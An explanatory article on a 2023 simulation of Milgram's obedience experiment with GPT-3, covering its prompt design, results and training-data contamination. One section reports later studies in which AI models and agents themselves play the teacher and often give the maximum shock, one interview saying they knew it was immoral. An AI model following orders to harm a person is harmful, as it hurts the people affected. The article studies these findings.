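# Gati Aher's simulation of the Milgram shock experiment with language models, and the memorization problem

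## What did Milgram find, and why simulate it with a language model?

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a study of obedience at Yale University. His subjects believed that they were giving painful electric shocks to a stranger, and most of them continued to the strongest shock when an experimenter in a gray coat told them to. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) describes a simulation of this experiment in which a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly sampling a likely next word, wrote the actions of 100 imaginary subjects. The model was almost certainly trained on text that describes Milgram's study and its results, so its output might reflect how people behave under orders, or it might only repeat published accounts of the study.

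### The 1963 experiment

Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reported on 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding communities. They had answered a newspaper advertisement or a letter seeking volunteers for a study of memory and learning. Typical participants were postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and laborers. Each man received $4.50 for turning up and could keep it whatever happened afterwards.

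In the laboratory, the participant met a stern experimenter, played by a high school biology teacher, and a likable 47-year-old accountant trained to pose as another volunteer. The experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning. The two men then drew slips of paper for the roles of teacher and learner. Both slips read "Teacher," so the participant always became the teacher and the accountant the learner. The experimenter strapped the accountant into an "electric chair" in the next room and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but did no permanent damage.

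The subject sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels above them went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock," and the last two switches were marked only "XXX." The subject gave the learner a word test. For every wrong answer, the subject had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move one level up for the next mistake. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to each right one. The learner never received a shock, though each subject had felt a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

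The learner made no protest until the 300-volt shock, the 20th, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts, and from then on the subject heard nothing from him. The experimenter told the subject to treat silence as a wrong answer and keep going. When a subject balked, the experimenter urged him on with up to four fixed sentences, which Milgram called prods. The first was "Please continue," followed if necessary by "The experiment requires that you continue," "It is absolutely essential that you continue," and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the subject still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. If he gave in but balked again later, the experimenter started over from the first.

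Milgram scored each man by his break-off point, the number of the last shock he gave before the session ended.

| Last shock given | Break-off point | Number of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 300 volts | 20 | 5 |
| 315 volts | 21 | 4 |
| 330 volts | 22 | 2 |
| 345 volts | 23 | 1 |
| 360 volts | 24 | 1 |
| 375 volts | 25 | 1 |
| 450 volts (the maximum) | 30 | 26 |

Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Of the 14 men who defied the experimenter, 9 did so directly after one of the victim's two bouts of pounding. The human data therefore have a distinctive shape, with complete compliance at first, a sharp drop when the victim protests, and then a long flat stretch. The well-known obedience rate of 65 percent (26 of 40) is imprecise because there were so few subjects, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 78 percent.

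The result surprised people who knew the setup. Milgram had given 14 Yale psychology seniors a detailed description of it and asked them to predict how 100 Americans would behave. On average they guessed that 1.2 percent would reach 450 volts, and the highest guess was 3 percent. The subjects' distress also surprised Milgram. Men sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and three had what Milgram described as full-blown, uncontrollable seizures. Many of those who obeyed to the end looked about as distressed as those who refused.

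### What the audio recordings add

Milgram's score counts only switch presses, but the subjects had other instructions too. In 2026, the psychologists David Kaposi and David Sumeghy published a study in *Political Psychology* of how well subjects followed those instructions. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes their method. They took 136 recordings of sessions from four versions of the experiment close to the standard one. They checked every shock against the five steps the subject was supposed to complete: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch, and read out the correct answer.

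Every fully obedient subject broke the procedure at some point, and on average they broke it in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences. Subjects who eventually quit broke it in 30.6 percent of theirs while they were still giving shocks. Some violations were omissions, such as forgetting to announce the voltage. Others, such as reading the next question over the learner's protests, defeated the purpose of the test, because a learner who can't hear the question can't answer it and is guaranteed another shock. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that obedient subjects talked over the learner in this way in 28.7 percent of the sequences with a protest, compared with 9.4 percent for those who later refused.

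Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific exercise had broken down, and that the experimenter's silence about this worked as a kind of coercion. If they are right, the usual picture of people dutifully serving a legitimate study needs revising. The two researchers accept that the recordings are weaker evidence on motive, because panic, forgetfulness and a deliberate attempt to cope could all sound the same on tape. The 48.4 percent figure also can't be assumed to hold for the 40 men in Milgram's 1963 article, because they heard only pounding from the learner, while the learner in these recordings shouts and screams.

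Researchers also dispute the role of the prods. In an earlier analysis of 140 sessions, which he describes in The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, Kaposi found that the mild first prod was by far the most common and almost always worked, whereas subjects tended to walk out when the experimenter argued with them. Robbins cites a related observation by the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam that only the fourth prod is a direct order, and that no participant continued after hearing it. Researchers now disagree about whether subjects gave the shocks because they identified with the experimenter, were coerced, or saw through the deception.

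This limits what a simulation can prove by matching the count of who pressed which switch, though it doesn't change the count itself. A simulated subject could press all 30 switches and still behave quite unlike the people on the tapes, and matching the numbers would not show why the humans obeyed.

### Turing Experiments

Gati Aher of Olin College of Engineering, Rosa Arriaga of Georgia Tech and Adam Tauman Kalai of Microsoft Research posted their paper in August 2022 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT language models.

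A language model starts with some text, called a prompt. It assigns a probability to each possible next word based on all the words before it, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The program picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose a prompt describes Milgram's laboratory and stops after "The learner selects a wrong answer. Mr. Wagner". The model might continue with "shocks the learner" or "hesitates." A second run can turn out differently because each word is picked at random. Changing the name to Ms. Huang can also change the probabilities. The model is writing a plausible next line about a character, which doesn't require it to have a personality of its own or to obey anybody.

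Aher and colleagues built their method on this and named it the Turing Experiment. The name alludes to the Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, since a Turing Experiment has to be a procedure that a computer can run. It takes two kinds of input:

- details of the participants, such as names, occupations or ages;
- where needed, the conditions of the experiment, such as the amount of money on offer or the sentence to judge.

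Each simulated session produces a record, a written log that includes the outcome being studied, which in the Milgram case is the number of shocks given. Researchers generate many records with different simulated participants and compare the overall pattern with what human subjects did.

This differs from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in front of a human judge. A machine can pass that test by playing one convincing character, which is little evidence that it can reproduce the spread of behavior in a population. Aher and colleagues wanted to find out which human behaviors a model simulates faithfully and which it consistently distorts.

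They tried the method on four classic studies. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the garden path study, subjects judge whether a sentence is grammatical when its most natural reading is misleading, as in "The old man the boat." In the Milgram experiment, 75 of the 100 simulated subjects gave every shock. In the wisdom-of-crowds study, many people estimate a quantity, such as the melting point of aluminum, and their combined guess is usually more accurate than most individual guesses. The largest models reproduced the human finding in all but this last study, where the simulated crowd was far too accurate.

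### Why simulate this experiment, and whether to

Milgram's study is an obvious candidate for simulation because repeating it on people is hard to justify. Aher and colleagues list the familiar objections that Milgram deceived his subjects, put them under enough stress to cause seizures and never clearly told them they could leave. If a model could stand in for the subjects, researchers might explore questions they can't study on people because of cost, law, privacy or morality. The paper's example is what to say to a suicidal person, where testing bad advice would lead to deaths. They present this as a hope for future models, and also suggest a more modest use, trying out the design of an expensive study before running it on people. They had a practical interest in the distortions too, since a tutoring program works badly if the student it simulates knows aluminum's melting point to the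 degree.

Researchers would most want to simulate human subjects where no human data exist, but they can check a simulation only against existing data, which the model may have read in training. Reproducing Milgram's results therefore supports the wider use of language models to simulate people only to the extent that the success comes from something other than having read about Milgram.

Aher and colleagues also had ethical doubts about the simulation. They cited an existing debate over whether it is wrong to torture simulated agents, and knew of no law or review-board policy against mistreating them. Their more concrete worry was that writing and reading unpleasant simulations may harm people. They also thought that some Turing Experiments should perhaps never be run, even if they would be accurate.

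### What the model may have read

By definition, a Turing Experiment should be "zero-shot," meaning that neither the procedure nor the model's training data may include earlier data from the experiment, since the model might otherwise just repeat them. Aher and colleagues concede that this ideal is hard to enforce when another organization has trained the model on a massive collection of text, and they later say that the training data almost certainly included descriptions of the experiments they simulated. Strictly speaking, their simulation of Milgram's own procedure therefore fails their definition, so they also wrote a version with a new setting and wording, in which the subject submerges a sleepy driver in water.

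How much the new version helps depends on which kind of prior exposure is the problem. "Memorization" often refers to three different things.

**Training-data contamination** occurs when a model's training text contains test material or results that researchers later use to evaluate the model. Examples would be a copy of Milgram's 1963 article or a textbook page with the result that 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts. The presence of such a passage in the training text does not show that the model can recall it or that it influenced a given output.

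**Verbatim memorization** is recall of specific wording or figures. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as recalling exact sequences of text, often from the training data. A model may be doing this when it completes "It is absolutely essential" with "that you continue", or when its simulated subjects start quitting at exactly 300 volts because that number appears in many accounts of the study.

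**Structural knowledge** is knowing how a kind of experiment is supposed to turn out, without recalling any particular text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, found a clear example outside the Milgram case. They gave language models the rules of a game that other researchers had used to study how groups settle on a shared word, and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science. Most models recognized a coordination game and stated the best move after a success. In one response, the model worked out how the game would end without naming the specific game. In the Milgram equivalent, a model would be given a story with no Yale, volts or learner, in which an official tells a volunteer to keep hurting someone who has begun to protest. The model might still write that most volunteers comply and a few rebel at the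 first protest, because such studies tend to turn out that way.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, makes a similar distinction about Solomon Asch's classic study of people who agree with a group's obviously wrong answer. A model that goes along with the group may be reproducing memorized statistics, may have recognized the experiment and supplied the behavior expected of a subject, or may have a general tendency to yield to social pressure.

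Structural knowledge is the hardest of these to separate from real skill at simulating people, since a good simulator also needs to know how people tend to act. The Yale seniors knew plenty about people and had the whole procedure in front of them, yet they expected almost nobody to reach 450 volts. If a model's simulated subjects mostly obey, the model has learned either something about behavior under authority that those students missed, or what people learned from Milgram's experiment.

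## How was the shock experiment simulated, and how far did the subjects obey?

Aher and colleagues wrote almost all of the text in the shock version of the simulation themselves. Their program builds a record of the session from fixed sentences about the laboratory, the learner and the experimenter, and the language model writes only what the subject does.

### The opening text

The record starts with about a page of introduction describing Milgram's setup at Yale, from the draw for the role of teacher to the sample shock. The subject's name varies (Ms. Wagner, for example), but the learner is always Mr. Wallace. A few details differ from the original, such as a fee of $5 instead of $4.50, but anyone who had read about Milgram would recognize the experiment at once.

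The program also writes the practice round that follows, in which Ms. Wagner gives two shocks. Both are described with the same form of sentence, in which she shocks the learner with a slight shock of a given number of volts and moves on to the next question. The prompt therefore contains two examples of obedience before the real session begins. Aher and colleagues note that language models often repeat phrases from their prompts. In the long record they print from this version, the model repeats the practice sentence almost word for word at one level after another, so some of the perfect obedience at low voltages may be copying.

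### One shock level at a time

The session proper has 36 stages. Thirty of them call for a shock, and in the other six the learner answers correctly and the subject should just move on. Each stage works like this:

1. The program adds the stage text, which gives the current voltage, mentions that the experimenter is sitting next to the subject, and describes what the learner does.
2. It writes the subject's name on a new line, so that the model continues with something the subject does and not with the learner or the experimenter.
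3. The model writes a free continuation, and the program keeps only the first sentence.
4. A two-choice prompt, explained below, settles whether that sentence means that the subject stopped the experiment. If so, the session ends.
5. If not, a second two-choice prompt settles whether the subject gave a shock. If the subject did what the stage required, the program moves to the next one.
6. If the subject disobeyed, the program adds one of Milgram's four prods and runs the stage again. A fifth act of disobedience in the same stage ends the session. The prods start over at each new stage.

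Everything stays in the record, so the model's earlier sentences become part of the prompt for later ones. The program samples from the model's probabilities without adjusting them.

The learner follows the same timing as in Milgram's experiment. He answers wrongly up to 300 volts, pounds on the wall at the 315- and 330-volt stages, and is silent from 345 volts on. A subject who quits at the first pounding has therefore given 20 shocks, as in Milgram's scoring. The first time a subject balks at the 315-volt stage, the experimenter tells the subject to treat silence as a wrong answer, as Milgram's experimenter did.

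### Turning sentences into data

Free text is hard to score because a subject might feel conflicted but shock the learner anyway, or deliver the shock and then break down in tears and quit. The program therefore quotes the sentence in a new prompt, which states that the experimenter noted whether the subject "did shock or did not shock the victim." The prompt ends with "Experimenter's note: Mr. Wagner did", and the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to "shock" and "not shock" as the next words.

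In general, for a prompt s and allowed completions c₁ to cₖ, the probability of the i-th completion is

pᵢ = p(s cᵢ) / Z, where Z = p(s c₁) + … + p(s cₖ).

Here p(s cᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the prompt followed by that completion. The prompt's own probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In a hypothetical example, the model gives "shock" a probability of 0.60 and "not shock" 0.20 after "Mr. Wagner did". Then Z is 0.80, and the probability of "shock" becomes 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Since this is greater than 0.5, the program records a shock.

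Z, which Aher and colleagues call the validity rate, measures how much of the model's probability falls on answers the program can use. In the studies built on such prompts, they reworded the prompts until Z was close to 1, and only then looked at the results. This was sensible, because a researcher who rewords a prompt while watching the results can end up steering the model toward the expected finding. Their table of validity rates covers their other three studies but not the shock experiment.

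Because of the 0.5 threshold, the program never picks a label at random, so the only randomness is in the free sentences. However, the same model writes the sentence and produces both labels, so a model with an unusual criterion for stopping would apply it throughout.

Aher and colleagues added the check for stopping after a pilot run in which the program checked only for shocks. The models kept writing that the subject had ended the experiment, but the program carried on with its next fixed line, so the record contradicted itself. The model would then write something to explain the contradiction, for example that the experiment had "restarted." Aher and colleagues compare these endings to men in Milgram's study standing up and leaving. In one record, Ms. Wagner presses a red stop button on the generator. The prompt mentions no such button, but the program reasonably counts this as quitting.

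With this fix, a simulated subject whose sentence passes the check for stopping leaves immediately, without hearing any of the prods that Milgram's experimenter would have used. In this respect, quitting is easier in the simulation than it was at Yale.

### The sample and the model

Aher and colleagues named the simulated subjects by combining the titles "Mr." and "Ms." with the ten most common surnames from each of five racial groups in United States census data. They ran one session for each of the 100 resulting names. Half the simulated subjects were therefore women, whereas all 40 of Milgram's were men.

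The published results come from a single model, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that the paper labels LM-5. (The paper's list gives six names for eight labels, but the last three labels belong to text-davinci-003, the ChatGPT model and GPT-4, all released after this experiment was finished.) Most other models available at the time could not handle prompts this long. In the Ultimatum Game, the smaller models' acceptance rates barely changed with the size of the offer, while LM-5 followed the human pattern. The published Milgram results don't allow the same comparison between models.

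### How far the subjects went

| Break-off point | Simulated subjects (of 100) | Milgram's subjects (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shock given) | 1 | 0 |
| 19 (285 volts) | 1 | 0 |
| 20 (300 volts) | 18 | 5 |
| 21 (315 volts) | 0 | 4 |
| 22 (330 volts) | 2 | 2 |
| 23 to 25 (345 to 375 volts) | 0 | 3 |
| 27 (405 volts) | 1 | 0 |
| 28 (420 volts) | 2 | 0 |
| 30 (450 volts) | 75 | 26 |

Of the simulated subjects, 75 percent went to the end, compared with 65 percent of Milgram's. A standard test for two proportions gives z of about 1.2, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but this does not show that the rates are equal. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 points below the human rate to 27 points above it. The interval is wide mainly because Milgram's sample was small.

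The simulated subjects also follow the same general pattern as Milgram's: almost everyone obeys until the learner first pounds on the wall, and then obedience drops suddenly. Aher and colleagues find the simulated disobedience more surprising than the obedience, because the prompt states what the subject should do and the model still writes that some subjects refuse.

After the first pounding, though, the two groups behaved differently. Of those who had given the 20th shock, 18 percent of the simulated subjects (18 of 98) and 12.5 percent of the men (5 of 40) stopped there. Of those who continued, 6 percent of the simulated subjects (5 of 80) quit later, compared with 26 percent of the men (9 of 35). The same test gives a z of about 2.9 for this second difference, though the counts are small and I chose the comparison after seeing the data.

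The simulated subjects therefore stopped at more similar points than Milgram's men. Of the 25 simulated subjects who stopped, 18 did so at the same step, compared with at most 5 of the 14 men who stopped. No simulated subject stopped directly after the second bout of pounding, but four of the men did.

The layout of the prompt could explain some of this. The stage texts are nearly identical up to 300 volts, and the pounding is the first major change. From 345 volts on, the text becomes repetitive again, and the learner never answers or makes a noise. A model that copies the earlier pattern while the text repeats, and departs from it when the text changes, would produce a sharp drop in obedience followed by a flat stretch, even if it had learned nothing about obedience. Aher and colleagues report no control run in which the text changes at the same point as the pounding but the learner doesn't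 protest.

### Why 100 sessions are not 100 people

The z-tests above treat each simulated session as a separate person, which makes the simulation look stronger than it is. Milgram's 40 men differed in upbringing, temper and views of authority, whereas the 100 sessions all come from one set of probabilities, and their prompts start out identical except for a name and its pronouns. Running the sessions is more like asking one novelist to write the same scene 100 times. More sessions would give a more precise estimate of how often this model, given this prompt, writes an obedient subject, but they would not show what another model would write, or what this one would write if someone reworded the introduction. Aher and colleagues describe language models as highly sensitive to wording.

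The names are supposed to make the simulated subjects differ from one another. The Ultimatum Game provides some evidence that they do, since pairs of names that made the model more likely to accept one low offer also made it more likely to accept others. In the Milgram simulation each name appears only once, so we can't tell whether Mr. Lopez and Ms. Huang behave differently because of their names or by chance.

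### What counted as stopping

The paper's text attributes all 25 early endings to the check for stopping, but its table shows that two came from five acts of disobedience in one stage. Aher and colleagues also list the last sentence of each of the 25 records. Many clearly describe the subject halting the experiment, ceasing to deliver shocks, or walking over to release the learner from the chair.

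Others are doubtful. In six records the subject only turns to the experimenter. One "looks to the experimenter who nods," another "checks with the experimenter," and a third reports that the learner is trying to pound on the walls. Milgram's experimenter would have answered with a prod. In two more records, the subject is about to give the shock or tries to, but the experimenter steps in. One of these experimenters remarks that the learner has had enough for today, which is nearly the opposite of Milgram's script.

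If all eight of these subjects had continued to 450 volts, the simulated obedience rate would have been 83 percent instead of 75, significantly higher than Milgram's 65 percent (z of about 2.3). Some of the eight would surely have quit anyway, but the close match between 75 and 65 percent still depends partly on how a language model classified some ambiguous sentences.

### Mr. Lopez

The longest record in the paper shows how the model fills in a character's behavior. The model describes Mr. Lopez's early shocks in the stock phrasing of the practice round. At 210 volts the learner answers correctly and Mr. Lopez should move on, but the model writes that he keeps increasing the shocks "despite the learner's screams of pain." The program reminds him of the correct procedure, and he goes back to the routine.

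When the learner starts pounding, Mr. Lopez shocks him "every 15 seconds until he provides an answer," an interval that isn't in the prompt. Over the next few levels he grows uncomfortable, sweats and shakes, panics, then becomes hysterical and tries to leave, but he still gives every shock. After the 405-volt shock, his 27th, he runs out of the room, which the program does not count as stopping. At the next stage he stays outside and refuses to continue through all four prods, and the experimenter ends the session. The program's check for stopping did, however, end the session of another subject who looked at the experimenter and got a nod.

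The model adds screams that appear nowhere in the prompt. At 345 and 420 volts, it writes of them right after the stage text has described the learner as silent. The 1963 procedure has no screams either, since the learner only pounds on the wall.

One explanation is that the model had learned from accounts of Milgram's other experiments. He ran many variations, and in the recordings that Kaposi and Sumeghy analyzed, the learner does shout and scream. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reports a similar obedience rate, 62.5 percent, for one of these later variations, the "new baseline" condition. Popular retellings also tend to merge the versions, so a model could easily learn to associate the 1963 setup with a screaming victim.

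But a writer who had never heard of Milgram might also make a man scream at 210 volts. Once the word is in the record, it is part of the prompt, so the model is more likely to use it again. The sweating and shaking match Milgram's description of his subjects, but most people would also describe a man in distress that way. The record doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When the model itself is the subject

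Two more recent studies put the model in the teacher's place and let it choose whether to give the shocks. Aher and colleagues had asked a different question, which was how human subjects would behave. A model could refuse to give a shock and still correctly predict that most people would give it, so the newer results don't directly confirm or undermine the earlier simulation, though people often mention them together.

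Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 models that anyone can download. They note that the earlier Milgram simulation used only text-davinci-002, which predates modern safety training. In their version, a model plays a teacher, Alice, who has 12 shock buttons and must say each time whether she has pressed the button or refuses. The learner, Bob, follows a fixed script in which he says "Ouch" at the fifth button, asks to stop at the ninth, and no longer responds after the eleventh.

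They ran eight variations of the experiment, with 30 trials per model in each. In the variation closest to Milgram's, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials, or about 20 percent. Three models account for nearly all of these:

| Model | Trials with the final shock (of 30) |
|---|---|
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 |
| gemma-3n-E4B-it | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 |
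| The other six models | 0 each |

The abstract's statement that most models "reached or approached the final shock level" is true of the furthest each model went in any of its 30 trials, but a typical trial often ended much earlier. The average last button in this variation ranged from 0.8 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 11.9 for LFM2-24B-A2B. Because the models differ this much, an overall obedience rate for "language models" mostly depends on which models the researchers chose. Pihlakas and Dagohoy did no significance testing, and they caution that their results may not carry over to closed models.

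Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa reports a much higher figure in the CTech interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. He describes 80 repetitions with AI agents based on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The agent continued to 450 volts in 79 percent of cases. This is hard to compare with the 20 percent above because the interview gives no breakdown by model. Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock in any of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's eight variations. But if Ben-Zion's four models had equal numbers of runs, the other three could account for at most 75 percent, so at least some Kimi runs must have reached 450 volts. Differences in the setup or the model version could explain why the Kimi results differ.

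Neither study disguised the experiment. Pihlakas and Dagohoy kept the word pairs, the electric shocks and the insistent experimenter. Ben-Zion gave the agents the same scenario as Milgram's human participants and did not tell them that it was a simulation. A model trained on accounts of Milgram's study could still recognize the scenario.

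## What did the new wording change, and what can it rule out?

In the submersion version, a volunteer at a company's laboratory plunges a sleepy driver underwater whenever she drives dangerously. Aher and colleagues wrote it because GPT-3 might have produced disobedient subjects in the shock version only because it associated disobedience with Milgram's experiment. The introduction to an early version of their paper lists a new analogue of the experiment as future work, so they probably added the scenario after finishing the shock version. They used the same program and model, and again simulated 100 subjects.

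### The new scenario

The record starts when the subject, for example Mr. Tran, and a Ms. Johnson arrive for a study of sleepiness on long drives. A coin flip makes Mr. Tran the speaker and Ms. Johnson the driver. The experimenter straps her into a driving simulator and injects her with a drug that slows her reactions and impairs her judgment. Mr. Tran sits in another room with a microphone, a monitor and a button. He reads a passage aloud and watches her drive. He moves on to the next passage if she drives safely and presses the button if she drives dangerously.

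| Element | Shock version | Submersion version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Yale University | A corporate laboratory |
| Payment | $5 | $100 |
| Cover story | How punishment affects learning | Which voices keep a sleepy driver awake |
| Victim | Mr. Wallace, the learner | Ms. Johnson, the driver |
| Punishment | Electric shocks from 15 to 450 volts | Submersion in water, the same each time |
| Harm, according to the experimenter | Extreme pain, no permanent tissue damage | Unpleasant suffocation, no permanent harm |
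| Victim's behavior after 20 punishments | Pounds on the wall and stops answering | Pulls over and honks her horn |
| After 21 punishments | Keeps pounding | Stays parked and keeps honking |
| After 22 punishments | Silence | Silence, still parked |

The biggest loss is the escalation. Each shock Milgram's subjects gave was only slightly stronger than the last, so they never had an obvious place to stop, and the labels on the switches showed them how far they had gone. Mr. Tran presses the same button every time. His prompt doesn't mention 30 steps or a maximum, and the experimenter says only that the experiment will last until the driver completes the course. The submersion version therefore tests whether simulated subjects will repeat a harmful act, but not whether they will escalate it in small steps.

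Two smaller changes affect how the prompt guides the model. The shock version's practice round describes a punishment, but the submersion version's preliminary run does not, so the model has to write the first submersion without an example. After that it can copy its own wording. In the record that Aher and colleagues print, the exact words "presses the submerge button and the driver is submerged in water" recur repeatedly for Mr. Tran. The new stage texts also leave out the reminder that the experimenter is sitting next to the subject, which the shock version repeats at every stage.

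### What stayed the same

The schedule is the same in both versions, with 30 punishments if the subject goes to the end, a protest after the 20th and silence after the 22nd. Aher and colleagues write that the setting and all of the template text are different, which is nearly true. The opening sentence is identical until it names the topic of the study. The experimenter also has the same series of prods:

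| Prod | Shock version | Submersion version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "please continue" | "please proceed with submerging the driver if she does not start driving safely immediately" |
| 2 | "the experiment requires that you continue" | "the experiment requires that you proceed with submerging the driver" |
| 3 | "it is absolutely essential that you continue" | "it is absolutely essential that you proceed" |
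| 4 | "you have no other choice, you must go on" | "you have no other choice, you must go on" |

The fourth prod is word for word the same. This overlap probably had little effect, because a subject hears the fourth prod only after disobeying repeatedly at a single stage, and none of the 25 early endings happened because the prods ran out.

The shared plot matters more. In both versions, two strangers volunteer for a study and get their roles by chance. The experimenter straps one of them down in the next room and assures them that the punishment does no lasting harm. The victim protests and then falls silent, while the experimenter insists on continuing. A reader who knows Milgram's study would probably recognize the plot within a page.

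### How far the simulated subjects went

| Submersions given | What the driver had just done | Subjects (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unusual | 3 |
| 13 | Nothing unusual | 1 |
| 20 | Pulled over and started honking | 12 |
| 22 | Fallen silent | 7 |
| 23 | Stayed silent | 1 |
| 24 | Stayed silent | 1 |
| 30 (the maximum) | Stayed silent | 75 |

Seventy-five subjects went to the end, the same number as in the shock version, but the stopping points are somewhat more spread out. Of the 96 subjects who gave the 20th submersion, 12.5 percent stopped there, which happens to be the same share as among Milgram's men. Of the 84 who continued, 9 (11 percent) quit later, compared with 6 percent in the shock version and 26 percent of Milgram's men. The difference between the two simulations could easily be due to chance (z of about 1.0).

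No simulated subject stopped at the second bout of honking, or at the second bout of pounding in the shock version. The text for that stage nearly repeats the text for the stage before it, while the two large drops come where the text changes. This fits the suspicion that the model's responses change whenever the prompt's wording does. But a driver who goes quiet after 22 submersions may have drowned, so a real person might well stop at that point too.

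The subject's instructions may also explain the first drop. They call for submersion when the driver drives dangerously, and a parked driver isn't doing that. A subject who leaves her alone is following the rule as the experimenter first explained it. The experimenter adds that she should be submerged for not driving only if the subject fails to press the button. The shock version has a similar gap, since silence isn't obviously a wrong answer, but a sleepy driver ought to pull over.

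The matching totals are partly luck. Even if the model's underlying obedience rate were exactly 75 percent in both versions, two runs of 100 would produce the same total only about once in 15 tries. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates extends about 12 points in either direction, so the underlying rates could differ noticeably.

Some changes in wording do affect such simulations. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) reports a later Milgram simulation with newer models and 50 subjects in each condition. GPT-4o's simulated subjects withdrew at level 29.4 on average in the baseline condition, but at level 5.5 when the prompt gave them a highly agreeable personality. The same change lowered DeepSeek V3's average only from 33.4 to 24.7.

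### Sentences that the program misread

Aher and colleagues wrote new two-choice prompts for this scenario. To the prompt that checks for stopping, they added that merely telling the driver to stop honking does not count as ending the experiment. The other prompt is for classifying whether the subject "did punish or did not punish" the victim, and it defines punishment as pressing the button.

The program still recorded three obedient subjects as having stopped the experiment. Aher and colleagues list the last sentence of each of the 25 records that ended early, and in these three the subject simply presses the submerge button. In a fourth, the subject decides to end the experiment but also presses the button, and it is reasonable to count that as stopping.

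Six more sentences don't describe a decision to stop. In three of them, the subject notices that the driver has fallen asleep. Another subject checks whether the driver is still in the apparatus, and another waits with the experimenter for her to start driving. The last subject sees that the driver has pulled over and "is no longer driving dangerously," and moves on to the next passage. Mr. Tran also moves on to the next passage after his driver falls silent, but in his case the program treats this as disobedience and the experimenter prods him.

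The total would have been 78 if the three subjects who pressed the button had continued to the end, and 84 if all nine doubtful subjects had. The list doesn't match the sentences to break-off points, so it's unclear how much of the drop after the 20th submersion came from such errors.

Mr. Tran's own ending is clearer, though odd. After the second prod, he "breaks character" and refuses to go on because submerging the driver seems cruel. His objection makes sense, but an ordinary volunteer wouldn't be playing a character. One record isn't enough to tell whether the model was writing the scene as a performance, perhaps because it resembled a staged experiment, or just produced a strange phrase.

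### What the result counts against

The new prompt removes Yale, the learner and the voltages, so the model has no "300 volts" to associate with quitting. A quarter of the sessions still ended early, most of them after the driver had begun to protest. If the model could write disobedient subjects only by recalling accounts of Milgram's study, the disobedience should have disappeared. Even allowing for the misread sentences, this is good evidence that the model didn't need Milgram's exact text or figures to produce the drop in obedience.

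The program has the driver protest after the 20th submersion, so the model only had to react to her protest. Its reaction is therefore not evidence that it had learned when people rebel.

The results with the new wording also don't show how the model produced the results of the shock version. It could have drawn on published accounts when the prompt described Yale and on something more general when the prompt described a driver.

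That more general source could be knowledge of how experiments with this structure usually turn out, which the new wording does little to exclude. Barrie and Törnberg found that models recognized the structure of a coordination game even though the original study's researchers had taken precautions against this. Aher and colleagues do not report checking whether text-davinci-002 connected the submersion scenario with Milgram's experiment.

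Aher and colleagues write that the new scenario addresses the concern about training data "at least in part," but acknowledge that at its core it is reminiscent of Milgram's experiment. They call this similarity "in some sense, inherent" if the goal is to test whether the simulation survives a change of setting and wording.

The reply is correct about robustness, because a story in which nobody orders the subject to hurt anyone could not test obedience. But Aher's paper also presents the scenario as a way to reduce the problem of prior exposure, and the unavoidable similarities could let a model recognize the experiment. Bose also compares a textbook experiment with a structurally identical one built from invented content. This is one of several comparisons designed to separate recall from other explanations.

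Also, nobody knows what people would do in the submersion scenario. Aher and colleagues plot Milgram's results beside their own but say that the two aren't directly comparable. Real volunteers might be less willing to obey a company's experimenter than a Yale scientist, or more willing for $100. They might refuse to drown someone who has parked. If only 20 percent would go to the end, the simulated 75 percent would be a serious error, and the agreement between the two versions would mean only that the model makes the same error consistently.

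The submersion version also lacks a control condition in which nobody tells the subject to continue. The program could have left Mr. Tran alone with the button, or had the experimenter tell him that he was free to decide. If about 75 subjects had still gone to the end, their behavior would have had little to do with obedience. More likely, the model would have been following the instructions in its prompt and continuing whatever pattern it had started.

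### New garden path sentences

Aher and colleagues also reworded two of their other studies, and comparing these helps to judge the submersion version. The original garden path test used 24 published sentences that are grammatical but easy to misread, such as "While Jim bathed the child that was blond and pudgy giggled with delight." Readers tend to assume that Jim is bathing the child, and then have to work out that he is bathing himself. Each sentence had a control version with a comma after the first verb, which removes the confusion.

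Aher and colleagues wrote 24 new sentences, including "While the butler answered the door that was large and green blew shut." Simulated subjects still judged the garden path sentences ungrammatical more often than the control sentences, and text-davinci-002 again showed the largest difference.

A finer pattern did not hold, because the kind of verb that had been harder for the simulated subjects in the published sentences was the easier kind in the new ones. Half of the sentences in each set use verbs such as "read," which can take an object or do without one. The other half use verbs such as "bathed," which without an object usually mean doing something to oneself.

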